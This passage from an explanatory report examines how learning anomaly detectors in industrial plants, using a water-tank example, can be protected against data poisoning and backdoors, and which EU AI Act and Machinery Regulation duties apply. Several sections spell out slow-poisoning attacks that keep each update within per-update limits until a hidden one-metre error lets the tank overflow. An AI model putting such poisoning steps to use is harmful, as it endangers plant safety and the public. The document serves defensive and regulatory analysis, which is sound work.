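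Their own method took 124 seconds and reached 97.3 percent. It stores only the malicious clients' last ten updates, uses a small clean dataset to estimate the harm those clients did, and subtracts it before the honest clients resume training. The attackers in this test poisoned every round until the server detected them. If an attacker had planted a backdoor in the first year and then behaved normally, the last ten updates would contain no trace of it.

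## Limiting what an update can change

An audit or rollback comes after a harmful update has run in the plant. Engineers can also limit in advance what any update can change, so that even a harmful update that passes every test has limited influence. None of the sensor experiments described earlier tested such limits against a backdoor, so we use the water tank as an example. Suppose its ageing level sensor's readings drift down by half a centimetre a week, and the detector raises an alarm when the reported and predicted levels differ by more than 30 centimetres.

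### Freezing the model

The plant could freeze the detector and replace it once a year. Poisoned readings would then have no effect until the next replacement, and engineers would have months to compare the data with inspection results before training on it. The 14 rounds of slow poisoning in the earlier example would take 14 years, compared with 14 weeks if the detector retrained weekly.

Freezing doesn't help if enough poisoned samples get past the checks, because the replacement then keeps its backdoor at full strength all year.

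The detector also gets worse as the sensor ages. After a year, genuine readings are 26 centimetres below the prediction, so a further drop of 5 centimetres sets off a false alarm. A fault that makes the sensor read too high goes undetected unless it adds more than 56 centimetres. The Merck team's predictions were also poor without retraining.

### Restricting parameters or predictions

A less drastic option is to freeze most of the model and let updates change only a few numbers. If g(x) is the level that the frozen model predicts, the plant could use

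prediction = a + b × g(x)

and retrain only a and b. This corrects a sensor that reads consistently low or has a stretched scale. A poisoned update can't teach the detector to respond to a ripple on the signal, because the ripple can affect the prediction only through g, which doesn't change. An attacker can still lower a, but that lowers every prediction at once, so genuine readings will set off alarms when the attack stops. The cost is that the detector can't learn more complicated changes, such as a new pump that fills the tank faster only when the outlet is shut.

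Limiting an update to a few parameters doesn't by itself prevent backdoors. *Attack on Prompt* showed that an attacker could plant one in learners that also trained only small sets of numbers. Those numbers could affect the model differently depending on the picture, whereas a and b apply the same correction to every reading.

The plant could instead let the whole model retrain but restrict its predictions. Engineers keep a trusted reference version, and the software moves any new prediction that is more than 10 centimetres from the reference's prediction back to the edge of that range. Let y be the reported level, p₀ the reference's prediction and p the updated model's prediction after this correction. Then, in centimetres,

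|y − p| ≥ |y − p₀| − |p₀ − p| ≥ |y − p₀| − 10

With a 30-centimetre threshold, any reading more than 40 centimetres from the reference's prediction still raises an alarm, whatever the update has learned and whether or not a trigger is present.

Engineers can therefore choose the range based on the tank's dimensions. This tank would overflow only if the sensor read a metre too low, but a poisoned update can hide an error of only 40 centimetres.

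The guarantee covers only what the update adds. If the reference contains a backdoor, or predicts the next level from earlier false readings, its prediction may be wrong. Real drift also uses up the allowed range, in this case after 20 weeks, and the error then grows until a technician recalibrates the sensor or engineers approve a new reference. Fault classifiers are harder to restrict this way, because "leak" and "bearing failure" aren't a measurable distance apart.

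### Delaying an update

In shadow running, the new version receives live readings alongside the old one, but its alarms go to a log instead of the operators. If a backdoor is triggered when the backup pump runs, which happens on three random nights a year, a four-week trial has about a 21 percent chance of including at least one of those nights. Even then, the log will look normal unless an overflow happens at the same time.

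Shadow running is more useful if engineers also test the new version on recordings of overflow attacks under many operating conditions. They can do this without disturbing the plant because the new version controls nothing. Waiting four weeks to deploy it adds only 2 centimetres of error from the ageing sensor, but after an abrupt change the delay does as much harm as a four-week quarantine of new data.

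A company with several plants can release an update in stages, starting at one site. In the federated example, nine of the ten plants would keep the old version during the trial, though they would also be later to adapt to real changes.

Staging works best against updates that do visible damage. If a bad update has a 10 percent chance of causing noticeable trouble at any one plant during the trial, using three pilot sites instead of one raises the chance of detecting it from 10 to 27 percent. An attacker can avoid this test by leaving the backdoor unused until the update reaches every plant. The pilot sites also need to include each type of gateway, because the compiled versions of an update can differ between them.

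Requiring human approval lets a reviewer refuse an update. CISA recommends keeping people involved in critical decisions and putting an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. A backdoored model scores well on tests, so a reviewer who sees only the scores will approve it. Someone who knows the plant can ask why the predicted level for one valve setting has been falling for months when nobody has repaired anything.

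At five minutes per approval, answering such questions for 1,000 devices with weekly updates takes about 4,300 hours a year, more than two full-time jobs. If reviewers hold back every update they can't explain, the detectors also fall behind real changes in the plant.

### A safety system that does not learn

The tank could have a float switch at 3.7 metres that cuts the pump's power through its own relay. Larger plants use safety instrumented systems, which have their own sensors, logic and shut-off equipment. Retraining can't change the height of the float switch because the switch doesn't use training data. In the overflow attack, the detector would raise no alarm and the PLC would keep the pump running, but the switch would stop the pump when the water was 30 centimetres below the rim.

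The switch also exposes the attack, because the display shows 0.5 metres while the water is at 3.7. If the switch fails once in 100 uses, an attacker would need 100 attempts on average to make the tank overflow, and nearly every failed attempt would alert the staff. A skilled attacker may try to disable the safety system first. In 2017, intruders used the Triton malware to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

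CISA also advises operators to set thresholds for falling back on conventional automation, such as a limit on how far an AI system's performance can drop. A backdoored model may never cross such a threshold, but the float switch doesn't rely on one because it responds only to the water level.

An attack can do many kinds of harm without crossing a safety limit. A backdoored fault classifier might label a worn bearing as healthy until the pump seizes, while the water level stays normal. It might also lead engineers to replace good pumps. If the attacker wants to shut the plant down, as in the Tennessee Eastman experiments, the safety limits help the attacker by triggering the shutdown.

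Shared sensors can defeat a safety system. If the overflow protection uses the same level sensor as the PLC, both will act on a false reading of 0.5 metres. A compromised gateway that carries both systems' readings has the same effect.

### Official guidance and the industrial standard

CISA's voluntary guidance from December 2025 recommends several of these measures. It advises operators to test an AI system on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the plant. It also advises them to define safe operating bounds and keep a backup of a known good state. Slow poisoning makes a good state hard to identify, because each version looks much like the previous one.

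In the guidance's example, a model with read-only access to plant data predicts when equipment will need maintenance, and a separate statistical check looks for outliers in its predictions. The check would catch a sudden jump, but it would miss slow poisoning if engineers kept recalculating what counts as normal from recent predictions. CISA also tells operators to keep refining their models with new plant data and to plan for data poisoning, but doesn't explain how to refine the models without increasing the risk of poisoning.

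IEC 62443 is the main series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. A plant that follows it groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls the connections between zones, called conduits. The standards define security levels from 1, for protection against casual or accidental misuse, to 4, for protection against well-resourced attackers. They also set requirements for plant operators, system integrators and product suppliers.

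Engineers could put the tank's PLC, training server and safety system in separate zones, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others. Controls on user identity and software integrity would make it harder to replace an update with a doctored one. But a compromised sensor with a valid identity can still send false readings through an approved conduit, and these controls don't test what a model learns from those readings. CISA notes that international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for ordinary IT systems.

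### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, including those intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the duties for these safety components to 2 December 2027. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain safety laws, such as lifts and pressure equipment. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026).

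A type of system that was on the market before the relevant date remains exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include those at many waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a design change. Routine weekly retraining probably doesn't, so an older detector could keep learning for years without having to comply.

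Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to remain accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. If such a system keeps learning after deployment, its developers must reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A detector that retrains only on readings it has accepted seems to create such a loop. The article also requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, but it sets no test for whether they are good enough.

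In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find legal shortcomings in these provisions and argue that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. Article 15 treats faults in the system or its environment separately from attacks by outsiders. It would therefore treat a worn sensor differently from an attacker imitating that wear, even if the readings were identical.

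Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide points out that the Act doesn't specify what data to record. Other articles require companies to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes.

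Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that an update's changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment, and that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment. Wide limits make reassessment less likely, but they also make slow poisoning easier. For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an independent body, so it may be the only party that has approved the limits.

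### Machinery that changes its own behaviour

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, it requires an independent body to assess safety components whose "self-evolving behaviour" comes from machine learning, as well as machines with such systems built in. This is stricter than the self-assessment that the AI Act allows for a water company's detector.

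The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could be hazardous, including while the machine is learning.

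The 2026 amendment moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Until the additions apply, possibly for more than 18 months, manufacturers will have to follow only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules on learning systems.

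The Machinery Regulation probably covers a learning system that stops a machine when someone comes too close, but probably not a detector that only warns operators about a tank's level.

### Who would have had to notice

Suppose a vendor sells a new type of tank detector to a water company in 2028. The vendor's documentation allows weekly retraining as long as no update moves the predictions on a fixed set of recordings by more than 5 centimetres. An attacker who controls the level sensor lowers the predictions by half a centimetre a week, so every update stays within the limit. After 140 weeks, the predictions are 70 centimetres too low. With the 30-centimetre threshold, the sensor can now report a level one metre too low without an alarm, and the PLC fills the tank to the rim.

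The detector might not count as high-risk. In draft examples, the European Commission classifies an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water system as high-risk, but not predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline whose safety systems work independently. The Commission treats anomaly detection for power grids as high-risk when it supports critical functions such as shutdown, but not when it only gives operators additional information.

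*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, mentions two further limits. The company using the system must be officially designated as a critical entity, and systems used solely for cybersecurity don't count. A vendor that sells the detector solely for catching cyberattacks could therefore argue that the high-risk duties, including the duty to protect the detector from poisoning, don't apply. Adding a float switch would prevent the overflow, but it might also strengthen the vendor's argument, because the detector would then be only one of several safeguards.

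If the detector does count as high-risk, the vendor has the duties of a provider and the water company those of a deployer.

| Who | Duty under the AI Act | What could have revealed the attack | Why it might not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, during design | Take measures against data poisoning and feedback loops (Article 15) | A test that adds up changes over many updates | The Act doesn't prescribe such a test |
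| Vendor, after the sale | Monitor performance throughout the system's life (Article 72) | The steady fall in predictions | The vendor may check only that each update is within the limits |
| Water company | Monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions (Article 26) | A comparison with a separate level gauge | The instructions may not ask for one |
| Independent assessor | None for this type of system (Article 43) | Nothing | The vendor assesses itself, and planned updates need no new assessment |

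The vendor has the clearest duty to notice. Researchers had described slow poisoning long before 2028, and limiting each update but not the total change leaves an obvious gap. Recital 155 also lists systems that keep learning as a reason for monitoring after sale. If the water company built the detector itself, it would have the vendor's duties as well as its own.

A regulator could argue that Article 43's exception no longer applies, because the vendor had planned for small corrections and had never assessed a detector that misses a one-metre error. But someone would have to discover the error first, and logs kept for only six months would cover 26 updates and 13 of the 70 centimetres.

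Mondaq's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents* explains that a separate directive requires water and energy companies to report disruptions to essential services within 24 hours. Such reports would come too late to help, because a poisoned detector doesn't disrupt anything until someone uses it to hide an attack.

If the vendor's documentation limited the total shift to 10 centimetres, measured from a trusted reference version, the attack would reach that limit in 20 weeks. An attacker who stopped just short of the limit could remain undetected indefinitely, but could hide an error of only 40 centimetres, which isn't enough to make the tank overflow.
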